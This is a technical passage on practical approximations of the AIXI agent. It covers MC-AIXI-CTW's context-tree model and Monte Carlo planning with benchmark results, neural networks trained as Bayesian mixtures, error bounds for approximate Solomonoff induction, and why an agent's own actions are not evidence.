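To use this method in an agent, Veness and colleagues encoded percepts and actions as bits and kept one context tree for each bit of the percept. Actions become part of the context for later predictions but do not change any counts. If the environment's rules are fixed and depend only on recent cycles that fit within the tree's depth, the expected total squared error grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles.

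### Planning by sampling futures

MC-AIXI-CTW approximates expectimax by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates an action, samples a percept from the mixture, updates the mixture as if that percept had occurred, and repeats these steps to a fixed horizon. It then includes the total reward in the running average for each history it passed through and undoes the simulated updates to the mixture. Because the mixture is updated during the simulation, the search's value estimates can reflect the value of gaining information.

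At each history in the search tree, the agent selects the action with the highest

average return + C × √(ln(visits to the history) / visits to the action),

with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that in 100 visits, action A was tried 90 times with an average of 0.6 and action B ten times with an average of 0.5. With C = 0.5, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.84, so the next simulation tries B. Outside the part of the tree already built, actions are random. With unlimited simulations, the estimates converge to those of expectimax.

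Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks. For eight of them, they report the resources it needed to come close to optimal play. They let the agent learn while exploring, then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. The last column is for a simpler planner that used the same model and number of simulations, but compared only the possible first actions, following each with random ones.

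| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Reward per cycle | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
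| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In most tasks the simpler planner did almost as well, so these results mainly test the learned model. The exception is extended tiger, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent has to listen for the tiger while seated, stand up, and then open the door with the gold. Random actions rarely complete that sequence.

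The ninth task was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Each cycle took up 26 bits and the trees covered only the last 96, so the agent's predictions used less than four cycles of history.

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where Veness and colleagues compared them. They acknowledge two main limitations. Learning an environment that requires large trees would take too much experience, so they thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. Planning far enough ahead to explore in a Bayes-optimal way also took too much computation, so during learning they made the agent act at random in at least 90% of cycles at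 first, and less often over time.

In preliminary experiments, replacing the random actions in simulations with predictions of the agent's own choices improved its performance. The later Self-AIXI and AIQI approximations changed the planning further but were still restricted to simple models of the data.

### Training a network to be the mixture

Neural networks can learn to predict much richer data than suffix trees, and under ideal conditions training turns them into Bayesian mixtures. Draw a source from a prior, generate a sequence from it, and train the network to minimise its log loss on that sequence. Repeat with a new source each time. The expected loss of a predictor ρ is then

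entropy of ξ + relative entropy of ρ from ξ,

where ξ is the mixture of the sources. Only the second term depends on ρ, and it is zero exactly when ρ equals ξ.

For example, suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. Among sequences that start with heads, 82% continue with heads, so predicting heads with probability 0.82 minimises the loss. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because after one head the probability that the sequence comes from the first coin is 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The network can learn this prediction without being told that there are two coins. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only through its memory of the symbols so far.

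With a universal prior over sources, the ideal result of this training would be Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate it by training networks on the outputs of programs run on universal Turing machines. They limited the programs' length and running time, with the idea that these limits would be gradually relaxed as networks and datasets grow. They conclude that such data can teach networks universal prediction strategies. However, no trained network can equal Solomonoff induction, because the network is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. A network that does only a modest amount of computation per symbol also could not predict the output of a secure cipher, even with more training data.

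### When a small average error hides a large one

Real training only approximates the mixture. Let η be the relative entropy of the trained predictor from ξ, in bits, totalled over the whole sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves that in an environment with prior weight w, the expected total squared error is at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂(1/w)) + √(η/w))².

If η = 0, this reduces to the usual bound of ln(1/w). Otherwise the error can grow in proportion to η/w.

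For an environment with a weight of one in a million, the ideal predictor's bound is about 13.8. With η = 0.01, the new bound is about 7,560. To keep the bound near 20, η would have to be about a millionth of a bit.

The paper also shows that errors of this size can occur. Suppose the environment produces a fixed sequence, and the mixture gives the start of that sequence a probability of one in a million. A flawed predictor agrees with the mixture everywhere else, but after this start it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,000 symbols. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit to the relative entropy, weighted by the one-in-a-million probability of the start, so the total is at most 0.01 bits. But if this environment is the true one, each flawed prediction has a squared error of 1/2, and the total is at least 5,000. Under the universal prior, the excess can be of order η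 × 2^K for an environment of complexity K.

The average excess, weighting environments by the prior, is at most η ln 2, or 0.007 in this example. An error of 5,000 in one environment adds only 0.005 to the average because that environment has such a low prior probability. A predictor can therefore score very well on a broad test and still fail in a particular case.

Designers can limit the prediction error on a rare family of environments by including more of it in the training data. If the family makes up 1% of the training sequences and η is 0.01 for the new mixture, the average error within the family is at most 8.9 above that of an ideal predictor trained on the family alone, however rare the family was in the original data.

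These results assume that test sequences are no longer than those on which η was measured. Extending them to longer sequences is an open problem, so a network trained on sequences of 1,000 symbols has no guarantee beyond the first 1,000 symbols of a test sequence.

### Actions are not evidence

A good predictor can still make a bad agent if it treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose there are two levers, each equally likely to be the good one. A network learns from recordings of experts who know which lever is good and pull it 90% of the time. The recordings do not show the rewards. The network then chooses its own actions by sampling from its predictions of what an expert would do.

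The network first pulls left or right with equal probability. If it pulls left, it predicts another left pull with probability 0.82, because in the recordings a left pull meant that the left lever was good with probability 0.9. If it pulls left again, the probability it gives to the left lever being good rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. It has become almost certain because of its own random choices, without receiving any information about the levers.

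Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed this mistake in sequence models in 2021 and showed that treating actions as interventions corrects it. An intervention can affect later percepts, but it carries no information about facts settled before it. The probability that the left lever is good then stays at 1/2 until a percept changes it. AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW already work this way, because only percepts change their beliefs.

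Training the network to predict only percepts would not be enough in this example. Even if the recordings showed rewards, the network would learn that a left pull is usually rewarded, because the experts pulled left when they knew it would be. The problem disappears if whoever chose the recorded actions knew nothing beyond the recorded history, for example if the actions were random.

Even with this correction, a planner can turn rare prediction errors into frequent bad decisions. Suppose a model correctly values 999 plans at 0.5 or less but values one worthless plan at 1. Its predictions are correct for 99.9% of the plans, but an agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted value will choose the worthless one.
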